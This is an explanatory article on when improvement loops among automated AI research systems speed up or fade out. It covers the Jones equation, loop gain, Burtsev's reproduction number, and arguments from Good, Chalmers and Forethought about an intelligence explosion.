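# When Improvement Loops among Automated Analysis Systems Accelerate

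## What a loop of automated analyses is

An automated analysis system is an AI system that does analytical work, such as running experiments, studying data, writing test problems or judging results. In an improvement loop, each system's output helps improve the next system, and the last system's output helps improve the first. Some loops speed up with each pass, some keep a steady pace and some fade out. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". By 2026, AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were running parts of such loops every day.

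Suppose a company has a language model that writes programs but often makes mistakes in long ones. The company gives a thousand of the model's failed attempts to one AI system, the analyst. The analyst finds that many failed because the model lost track of a value that changes many times while a program runs. A second system, the problem writer, turns this finding into five thousand short exercises. Each contains a small program and a question about the final value of one variable, and running the program gives the correct answer. A third system, the trainer, has the model attempt the exercises and adjusts it so that correct answers become more likely. The company then replaces the analyst with the improved model. Finding where an attempt went wrong takes the same skill that the exercises taught, so the new analyst finds causes that the old one missed, and the process repeats with better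 findings.

The chain becomes a loop because it returns to the analyst. The analyst gets better only if the improvement is in a skill that the loop uses. If the analyst had found that the model misspells French place names, the same steps would have improved the model's spelling but left the analyst no better than before.

The time that an improvement needs to go once around and come into use is the loop's cycle time. People often account for much of it. Anthropic's AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools such as a code editor, spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to company figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

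### What one system passes to the next

Real loops are longer and less tidy than the invented example, but the systems in them pass on four kinds of thing: data, tasks, judgements and tools.

Data are the results, findings or examples that another system learns from or reasons about. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which several Claude agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares them with two human researchers, who took about a week to close roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry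 over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

Tasks are problems or assignments that one system sets for another. In one common training method, an AI role called the proposer writes problems and another, the solver, learns by trying to solve them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found a line of work that needs no human-written problems and starts with only a base model, which is a model fresh from its initial training on large amounts of text. Agents also assign tasks in ordinary work. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), counted both the agents its researchers started and the agents those agents started in turn.

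Judgements are decisions about whether a result is right or good enough. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic's test of the reviewer on past changes showed that reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, so the reviewer mostly checks the work of other copies of Claude.

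Tools are the code and algorithms that make another system's work faster or cheaper. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, searches for new algorithms, and Chen and colleagues cite it as a case where the discoveries are used in the infrastructure of AI development. Anthropic tests each model it releases for a similar ability. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test covers one narrow task with a goal that people set in advance, so the 52-fold speedup doesn't show how much faster Anthropic trains its full-size models.

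Loops also differ in how people are involved. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic signal such as a test result determines what counts as an improvement, and people audit the outcome and control what goes into use. A closed loop has no human review. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed uses an automatic signal with people auditing. They add that outsiders can see industrial practice only through what the laboratories publish, so the survey may have missed the most advanced loops.

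### The quantities that describe a loop

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it does better on examples. It takes computing power, or compute, and AI companies use their research compute in three ways. They do a final training run to produce a model for release. They run experiments, including many training runs that test ideas and never become products. They also run finished models, which is called inference, so that the models can do research work themselves.

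In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. They found no public data on how much compute laboratories use to run models for research. OpenAI has since reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was consuming more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000.

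Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability, so it doubles when the computing power needed halves. For example, between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. That is nine and a half doublings, or one roughly every nine months. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold gains a year. The low estimate covers only the initial stage of training for small models, while the high one covers every stage of building a model.

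Researchers track ability itself with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test problems. CORE-Bench, for instance, tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to a perfect score fifteen months later. At that point the benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure progress.

A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles each time a fixed period passes, and that period is called its doubling time. For example, the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, grew from about an hour and a half in early 2025 to twelve hours a year later, which is three doublings in twelve months. Before that, it had been doubling every seven months. Exponential growth looks like acceleration on an ordinary chart because each doubling adds more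 than the last, but economists say growth accelerates only when the growth rate rises, so that the doubling time shrinks.

Finally, elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. For an output *Y* and an input *X* it is

ε = ∂ log *Y* / ∂ log *X*.

If *Y* = *X*^*a*, the elasticity is *a*. Doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.41 when the elasticity is 0.5, by 2 when it is 1, and by about 2.83 when it is 1.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes a model 0.8% more capable, and a 1% more capable model gets 0.5% more research done, then the gain in efficiency yields only 0.4% more research. If any link has an elasticity near zero, an improvement has almost no effect around the loop, whatever happens in the other links.

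### Four claims that are easy to confuse

In its broadest sense, recursive self-improvement means AI contributing to the making of better AI, whether or not people still take part. Many writers mean something narrower. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI development, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to fully autonomous development. A debate about whether recursive self-improvement "has begun" can therefore be a debate about vocabulary. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their models and separate four ideas, which amount to the following claims:

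- **AI helps with AI research.** The output of today's systems becomes an input to tomorrow's.
- **AI could do all of AI research.** Without people, AI systems could make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost.
- **Progress sustains its own acceleration.** AI ability keeps speeding up while the number of researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.
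- **Ability grows without limit in finite time.** On paper, the curve reaches infinity at a particular date.

Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses it more loosely, to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

AI's help with AI research is no longer in dispute, but this doesn't show that AI could do all of the research. The help may not extend to the parts that matter most, such as choosing what to work on. OpenAI found in 2026 that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, even as their use grew in every category of research work. Anthropic reported that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement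 and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, concluded that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

The laboratories' own figures place AI research in late 2026 somewhere between AI-assisted and fully automated. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised, and it did not work fully on its own in any area. OpenAI reported in September that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although over half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Neither figure measures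 how much AI speeds up research, which METR examined at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even complete automation would not guarantee acceleration, because each further improvement tends to take more effort than the last. Imagine a company where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and every doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles the amount of research they complete in a month. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, it also takes one and a half times as long. A doubling that takes six months is followed by one that takes nine, then one that takes thirteen and a half, so progress slows despite full automation. If each doubling needed only one and a half times as much research as the last, it would take three quarters of the time, and progress would speed up.

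Acceleration does not need complete automation either. The definition holds the number of human researchers constant, but that number can be well above zero. It also excludes growth in outside inputs, which makes the historical record hard to interpret. The doubling time for task length fell from seven months to about four, but the laboratories were also expanding. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Hiring and chip purchases may therefore explain a great deal of the speed-up.

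Even if progress sustained its own acceleration, ability could still remain finite on every date. Suppose the *n*th doubling takes twelve months divided by *n*, so the first takes twelve months, the second six, the third four and the fourth three. Each doubling is faster than the one before, but the sum 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … has no upper limit, so an endless series of doublings takes endless time. If each doubling instead takes 90% as long as the one before, 12 + 10.8 + 9.72 + … adds up to 120 months, and the formula gives infinite ability after ten years. Ability becomes infinite on a finite date only if the doubling times keep shrinking quickly enough forever.

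They may not shrink for long, since elasticities can change as a system improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI is good at improving. The total computation is the sum of what the two parts use, so if they start out equal, even an infinite improvement in one would at most halve the total. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI began to improve the other part. They call this a growth spurt, and while it lasted, it could meet the definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

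## The threshold between speeding up and fading out

A loop speeds up when each improvement adds more research effort than the next one needs, and it fades when it adds less. Economists could express this condition long before AI systems did any research, using an equation Charles Jones published in 1995 for how ideas accumulate in an economy. Most economic models of AI progress start from that equation, whatever they conclude.

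### The Jones equation

Let *A* be the stock of ideas, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and let *L* be research labour, the amount of research work going on at one time. The equation gives the speed at which *A* grows:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to labour, and it is at most one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers produces about 1.5 times as many new ideas per month.

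The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows. With β at 0.5, doubling the stock raises the flow of new ideas by a factor of only 1.41, so the percentage growth rate drops to 71% of what it was. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains why AI research should behave this way. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already made some of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web.

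If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes more than eleven years. Only a growing workforce can keep the pace steady. For every doubling of efficiency, labour has to rise 1.78-fold if λ is 0.6, and 2.69-fold if λ is 0.35. In Jones's account of the whole economy, a growing population supplies the extra labour.

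### When AI supplies the labour

In a loop, the AI systems themselves can supply it. Suppose they do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power *C*. If an improvement halves the computing power that a system needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so

*L* = *C* × *A*.

This treats savings in training a model and savings in running it as one quantity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects the two to improve at roughly similar rates for language models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts the AI labour into the Jones equation and gets

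d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on *A* is positive, so the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The condition for speeding up is therefore

λ/β > 1.

The workforce figures above lead to the same conclusion. When efficiency doubles, AI labour also doubles, which is more than the 1.78-fold rise needed when λ is 0.6 but less than the 2.69-fold rise needed when λ is 0.35. Computing power multiplies the growth rate but does not affect the exponent, so a company that doubles its chips once will progress faster from then on, but this won't change whether its loop speeds up or fades out.

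The ratio λ/β also equals the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort sustained over time. For the fully automated company described earlier, where each doubling of efficiency took three times as much research as the last, the returns are 0.63 if the researchers never duplicate work. Under the same assumption, if each doubling had taken one and a half times as much research as the last, the returns would be 1.71. In this simple loop, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the labour, so the returns to research equal the loop gain.

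### A worked example

The time that a doubling takes depends on *A* in the same way as the growth rate, only inverted. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this rule, with an extra term for experiments, to simulate progress one doubling at a time. Here are three loops in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months:

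| | λ = 0.35 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop gain, λ/β | 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.11 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Second doubling | 6.7 months | 6 months | 5.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 15.3 months | 6 months | 3.2 months |
| First ten doublings together | 8.3 years | 5 years | 3.7 years |

When λ is 0.6, the shrinking doubling times add up to 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years. The first ten doublings take half of that time, and each further ten take half of what is left. After seven years the formula gives forty doublings, a trillionfold gain, with five and a half months still left. A real system would reach some limit long before then. Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve to infinity, and he reads the curve as a description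 that fits for a while and then stops fitting.

The ratio λ/β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but λ also affects how quickly the pace changes. In the table, a loop gain of 0.7 makes each doubling take 11% longer than the last. Forethought works through a loop with the same ratio but no duplicated work (λ = 1, β = 1.43), in which each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

The derivation assumes that λ and β stay constant, which is far from certain. Automation would enormously increase the number of researchers, and Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the assumption that doubling that number always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.45 as AI researchers multiplied, the loop gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the acceleration would end. The model may also underestimate acceleration.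 Ord points out that *A* measures how efficiently a system runs, so the equation describes more copies of the same researcher but no smarter ones. He therefore treats it as something of a lower bound.

The exponents are also uncertain. Forethought's range for the returns, 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2, includes values above and below the threshold.

### Multiply along each path, then add

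In practice, an improvement in efficiency passes through several steps before it produces another. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule for any number of steps. They represent each quantity as a point and each effect of one quantity on another as an arrow with an elasticity. For every path from efficiency to new improvements in efficiency, they multiply the elasticities along the path, then add up the products. With outside inputs fixed, growth speeds up if the total is above one, is exponential if it is exactly one, and fades if it is below one.

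The simple loop has two paths. In the direct path, the existing stock of ideas affects how easily researchers find new ones, with an elasticity of 1 − β, or 0.5 in the example. In the indirect path, a 1% gain in efficiency brings 1% more AI labour, which brings 0.6% more new ideas, so this path contributes 0.6. The total is 1.1, which is Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.35, the total is 0.85.

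A longer chain usually weakens the loop. In the earlier example of a chain, a 1% gain in efficiency yielded only 0.4% more research. With λ at 0.6, the path through AI contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Adding the direct path brings the total to 0.74, so the loop fades. With the same λ and β, the loop sped up when efficiency turned into labour one for one. To reach the threshold, a 1% gain in efficiency would have to yield about 0.83% more research.

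Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the rule by subtracting the direct path from both sides and dividing by what remains on the right. For the simple loop, 0.5 + 0.6 > 1 becomes 0.6/0.5 > 1. The left-hand side is now the loop gain, which is 1.2 for the simple loop and 0.24/0.5 = 0.48 for the longer chain. The loop gain differs from the undivided total, but both always fall on the same side of one as long as β is positive.

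Research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments use computing power, which the simple model holds fixed. Forethought's simulations assume that AI labour and experimental computing power each account for half of the research input, so a 1% rise in labour yields only 0.5% more research. Adding this assumption to the worked example would reduce the path through AI from 0.6 to 0.3 and the loop gain from 1.2 to 0.6. People who agree on λ and β can therefore still disagree about whether the loop would speed up, depending on how much they think experiments matter.

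Tadepalli's model also drops the assumption that AI can do all of the research. AI can do some tasks, only people can do the rest, and doing a great deal of one task only partly makes up for neglecting another. Better technology then helps in two ways. It raises the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on the tasks open to AI, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. It also raises the share of tasks that AI can do at all, which he calls capability. Each has its own ratio, and lasting acceleration requires both of them to exceed one:

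efficiency ratio = λη/β

capability ratio = λμ/((1 − *s*)β)

When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ%. The parameter *s* measures how easily one task can substitute for another, from zero (no substitution) to one. If η is 1, the efficiency ratio equals λ/β, as in the simple loop.

Gains in efficiency and gains in capability cannot replace each other. If efficiency improves while capability stays put, the tasks that only people can do end up limiting research. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for *s* and half of the tasks automated, even unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold. If capability improves while efficiency stays put, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and *s* at 0.61, the capability ratio exceeds one only if each doubling of technology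 automates at least a fifth of the tasks that still need people. In this model, AI research can keep accelerating even though it never becomes fully automated.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold using the mathematics of stability. If a small extra improvement leads to a larger one after a trip around the loop, the loop amplifies it. Otherwise, the loop damps it. Similarly, an epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average.

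Burtsev's model separates four things that the Jones exponents partly blend together:

- **Gain**, *a*: how strongly a rise in AI capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got lost on the way.
- **Surviving fraction**, χ: the part of that gain, between zero and one, that makes it through testing, integration, training and release into the next system.
- **Rising difficulty**, σ: how quickly research becomes less productive as capability advances.
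- **Delay**, τ: the time before an improvement comes back as higher research productivity, which is the loop's cycle time.

The loop amplifies improvements when the reproduction number, χ*a*/σ, exceeds one. Suppose the gain is 0.8, three quarters of it survives and σ is 0.5. The reproduction number is then 0.75 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.2. If the company's AI systems start to produce changes faster than its reviewers can check them, and the surviving fraction drops to a half, the number falls to 0.8 and the loop fades, even though the models are as good as before.

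The surviving fraction describes the whole development process, so it can be high even when people are heavily involved, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. It can also be low in a fully autonomous process if most of the output fails its tests.

In the simple case, Burtsev's reproduction number equals the economists' ratio. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a 1% gain in efficiency is always the same distance. The growth rate from the Jones equation with AI labour contains *A*^(λ−β), which is *A*^(−β) times *A*^λ. The first factor captures rising difficulty, so σ equals β. The second captures feedback from AI labour, so χ*a* equals λ. The reproduction number is then λ/β, which is 1.2 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Delay does not appear in this ratio, so it does not move the threshold. It does affect how fast a loop amplifies, which matters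 for Burtsev's argument that acceleration will be limited.

The letter *r* is confusing here because different papers use it for different quantities. In Forethought's papers, *r* is the returns to research, λ/β, with an adjustment for experiments in some versions. Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Tadepalli uses *r* with different subscripts for two ratios. Burtsev's *r* is the baseline speed of research and has no threshold. For the loop with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, Forethought's *r* is 1.2 and Ord's is 1.1. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but the same value above 1 implies different rates of acceleration. With β at 0.5, an *r* of 1.1 means that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last in Ord's sense, and about 3% less in Forethought's.

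### Loops among several systems

This section has so far considered a single loop, but in practice loops are connected. One company's discoveries reach others through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs, and inside a company one automated system feeds several more. Checking whether any single loop passes the threshold is therefore the wrong test.

Suppose two laboratories each have a loop gain of 0.7. If they work separately, a one-unit improvement in either laboratory produces 0.7 units after one cycle, then 0.49, then 0.34, and dies out. Now suppose that each unit of improvement in one laboratory also produces 0.4 units in the other. If both start with one unit, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units after one cycle and 1.21 after two, so improvements that would die out in either laboratory alone now grow.

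The result is the same if only the first laboratory makes the original discovery, although it takes longer to show. After one cycle the first laboratory has 0.7 units and the second has 0.4. After two cycles they have 0.65 and 0.56, and after three 0.68 and 0.65. The total grows by 10% each cycle. The first laboratory's amount shrinks for two cycles and then starts to grow, because improvements it passed on are coming back from the second. The two parties could also be a system that writes problems and a model that learns from them.

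Sharing improvements raises the joint gain only if they travel both ways. If the second laboratory learns from the first but passes nothing back, the joint gain stays at 0.7. The second gets a temporary boost, but improvement then fades in both. When two systems have the same gain alone, their joint gain is that gain plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. Transfers of 0.4 in one direction and 0.1 in the other give 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, still below the threshold.

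For more systems, the gains form a matrix, with a row for each system that receives improvements and a column for each system that produces them. After a few cycles the mix of improvements settles, and the total is then multiplied by a fixed factor each cycle. This factor, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, is the joint gain. Burtsev proves that, for loops with no delay, the whole network amplifies small improvements when the joint gain exceeds one, even if every system's own gain is below one. In one of his scenarios, offered as an illustration and not a forecast, several competing blocs are each below the threshold, but exchanges between the leading ones bring the joint gain to about 1.15.

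The gains of different loops can sometimes be added together. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) does this for AI that improves software, designs better chips and builds more chips. Adding works because all the loops feed one shared pool of AI labour, so better chips help software research as much as they help chip design. If software has a gain of 0.7 and chip design has 0.5, the joint gain is 1.2. The two laboratories had a joint gain of 1.1 rather than 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 because each kept part of its gains to itself.

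The most general of the economic models uses the same matrix rule. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describe a network in which research in one part of the economy makes research in other parts more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule in models where several quantities build up at once, such as algorithmic efficiency, data and chips. Their matrix includes the direct path, while Burtsev's divides by rising difficulty instead, so the two give different values for a network, but both values fall on the same side of one.

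### Why speed is weak evidence

A high pace of progress is weak evidence about the loop gain, because the gain measures how that pace will change. In Forethought's example with returns of 0.7, AI takes over all the research when efficiency is doubling in a month. The following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in under a year.

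A rising pace of improvement doesn't show that a loop can sustain itself, because growing computing power can speed up a loop that would otherwise fade out. If computing power triples every year in the fading loop from the worked example, with λ at 0.35 and β at 0.5, it grows nearly as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has been growing. In the long run, efficiency then doubles λ/(β − λ), or about 2.3, times for every doubling of computing power. That is a thirteenfold gain every year, or a doubling about every 3.2 months. If efficiency were doubling every six months when computing power began to grow, the doubling time would shrink to about 3.6 months after five years and then level off near 3.2.

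The loop with a gain of 1.2 and no new chips also reaches a doubling time of about 3.2 months, at its tenth doubling. Someone could easily confuse the two loops from a chart of efficiency alone. Without new chips, however, the other loop would slow down, while this one would keep speeding up.

The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a loop that has crossed the threshold may show little sign of it at first. In the worked example, efficiency improves about 4.2-fold in the first year with a gain of 1.2 and about 3.7-fold with a gain of 0.7. Published estimates of the real yearly improvement differ by far more than that, so nobody could use one to tell the two loops apart. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that when the loops are only just strong enough, the explosion may take many decades to arrive.

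In Burtsev's model, crossing the threshold causes no sudden change because the growth rate of a lead passes smoothly through zero. A small lead shrinks very slowly just below the threshold and grows very slowly just above it. For a loop with a gain of 1.2, a β of 0.5, a starting pace of one doubling every six months and a half-year delay, his formula gives growth in the lead of about 10% a year. A 1% lead would become 1.1% after a year, a change smaller than the noise in any benchmark.

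Crossing the threshold also doesn't have to coincide with a milestone in ability, such as AI that matches a human researcher. The crossing depends on the balance of gain, surviving fraction and difficulty, so a company could cross the threshold by improving its testing process while its models stayed the same. Burtsev therefore recommends estimating the gain and the rising difficulty separately over successive development cycles, because the slope of a benchmark curve mixes them with everything else that makes progress fast.

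## The view that the loop will sustain its own acceleration

Some researchers expect the loop gain to exceed one once AI systems do most or all of AI research. The oldest form of their argument has no equations and starts from a claim about what a good designer can do. Later writers have repaired one of its steps.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Much of his paper is about how to build one, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The argument about what would follow takes only a few lines:

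1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
3. People designed the first machine, so a better designer can design a better machine.
4. Each better machine can design a still better one, at no rising cost.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He stated the second premise and assumed the third, but he never stated the fourth, on which the conclusion mostly depends. Without it, the argument supports only one step of improvement. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 40% better, that machine designs one 20% better than itself, the next gain is 10%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever much more than twice as good as the first. Even steady gains are not enough if the design work needed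 for each step grows faster than the machines' ability to do it.

In 1962, Good suggested that if people could build a machine with the intelligence of a baby, a small percentage increase in cost would buy a baby Newton. They could then teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. This is a reason to think machines could cross the range of human intelligence at little extra cost, but it doesn't show much about the cost of going beyond that range.

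### Two repairs

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, modeled the loop mathematically in 1985, but philosophers mostly made the argument in words. David Chalmers set it out carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished AI at the human level from AI+, which exceeds it, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents this.

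The move to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can then design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 25 generations the machines are more than ten times as intelligent as the first. This replaces Good's fourth premise with a claim that people can examine and deny, and Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the ways it could fail. He also saw that the argument doesn't need a single measure of general intelligence, just some ability that helps to produce more of itself and whose growth also increases the other abilities people care about. The thesis concerns the size of each step and doesn't specify how long each one takes.

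In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, asked what return a mind gets on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using its thinking to obtain better algorithms, faster computers or larger brains that then do more thinking. He looked for evidence in chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. Brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and because a large brain uses a great deal of energy, each increase must have brought enough benefit to outweigh the extra energy it used. Yudkowsky also discussed the problem that the human case may be unusually favourable, since only a species that had kept benefiting from extra intelligence would be around to ask the question.

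He called measuring these returns an open problem, but he expected an explosion and allowed that it could last "months or years, or days or seconds". His framing resembles that of the economists, whose loop gain is also a return on reinvested research, but they had the advantage of data on how fast algorithms improve and how many people work on them.

### Researchers that can be copied

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, gave the argument its modern form. It requires AI systems that can do all the tasks of AI research about as well as the people who do them now, not a machine that surpasses every human. Its force comes from the large number of such systems.

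Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, the company would have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. In 2025, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide did research on AI software, and most were not trying to advance the most capable systems.

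GovAI made a similar estimate in 2026 using a different method. OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of words, each day. Models attempting research tasks that would take a person up to eight hours wrote about 500,000 tokens per attempt. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million workers, with a range of two million to 200 million, whereas leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate includes all of the company's capacity for running models, much of which serves customers, and assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than current ones.

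That assumption could easily be wrong at first. Eth and Davidson point out that an early system might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. They expect the thinking time needed to fall soon afterwards, because the copies would be working on efficiency.

Greater efficiency also increases the number of automated researchers, who can then find further efficiency gains. GovAI estimates that even at the current pace of these gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The first effect would be a jump in the pace of research. Eth and Davidson assumed that efficiency was doubling about every six months and guessed that the extra labour might shorten this to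 a month or two. Progress would then speed up further only if the returns to research exceeded one, which they thought more likely than not, based on past improvements.

None of this requires new chips. A better algorithm can go into use almost at once, whereas chip factories take years to build, a delay that people used to cite when they doubted that AI could improve itself quickly. Governments would also lose one of their main ways to control AI, since many proposals for regulating it rely on tracking chips or limiting the computing power used in training.

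A fast loop would matter little if it soon hit a ceiling. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that ceiling to lie just above human ability. Humans were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and the first design to reach that point is unlikely to be the best possible one. They also expect the first fully automated researchers to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave room for large gains in efficiency. This evidence is indirect, but it makes it hard to argue that the loop would stop immediately.

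### Experiments and training time

The simple argument leaves out the chips that experiments need. Past efficiency gains all came while computing power was growing quickly, so the additional chips may explain much of the progress that the argument attributes to researchers.

Eth and Davidson have several answers. Gains in efficiency reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. A very large workforce could check each experiment for bugs before it ran, choose the most promising ones, and stop each as soon as the result was clear. It could also move to work that needs few chips, such as improving the software tools and instructions around a finished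 model.

The first of these answers is weaker than it looks. If companies use their efficiency gains to train larger models, and useful experiments have to grow in step with the models, each experiment needs as much compute as before. GovAI concludes from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in that case. It is unknown whether experiments do have to grow in step. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware could make new ideas run out faster, since many easy improvements have come from being the first to work at a new scale. To allow for this, they lowered their estimate of the returns to a range centered on one on a logarithmic scale.

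Training time is a different problem, because a leading model can take three months or more to train and adding researchers does not shorten that. Developers can make some improvements without waiting, by continuing to adjust a finished model or giving it better tools. When a new model is necessary, Eth and Davidson propose using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training run. In their example, training starts at two months and efficiency improves thirtyfold. The developer uses a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable.

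If the developer could repeat that split with every generation, the runs would last 60, 20 and about 7 days, and an endless series of them would fit into 90 days, so training would delay the acceleration but not prevent it. But the developer would need another thirtyfold gain before each run, and the portion used for speed adds nothing to ability. GovAI found no direct evidence on how far such workarounds can go. Eth and Davidson call an intelligence explosion from software "at least decently likely", and add that nobody can be confident either way.

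### A simulation of speed and size

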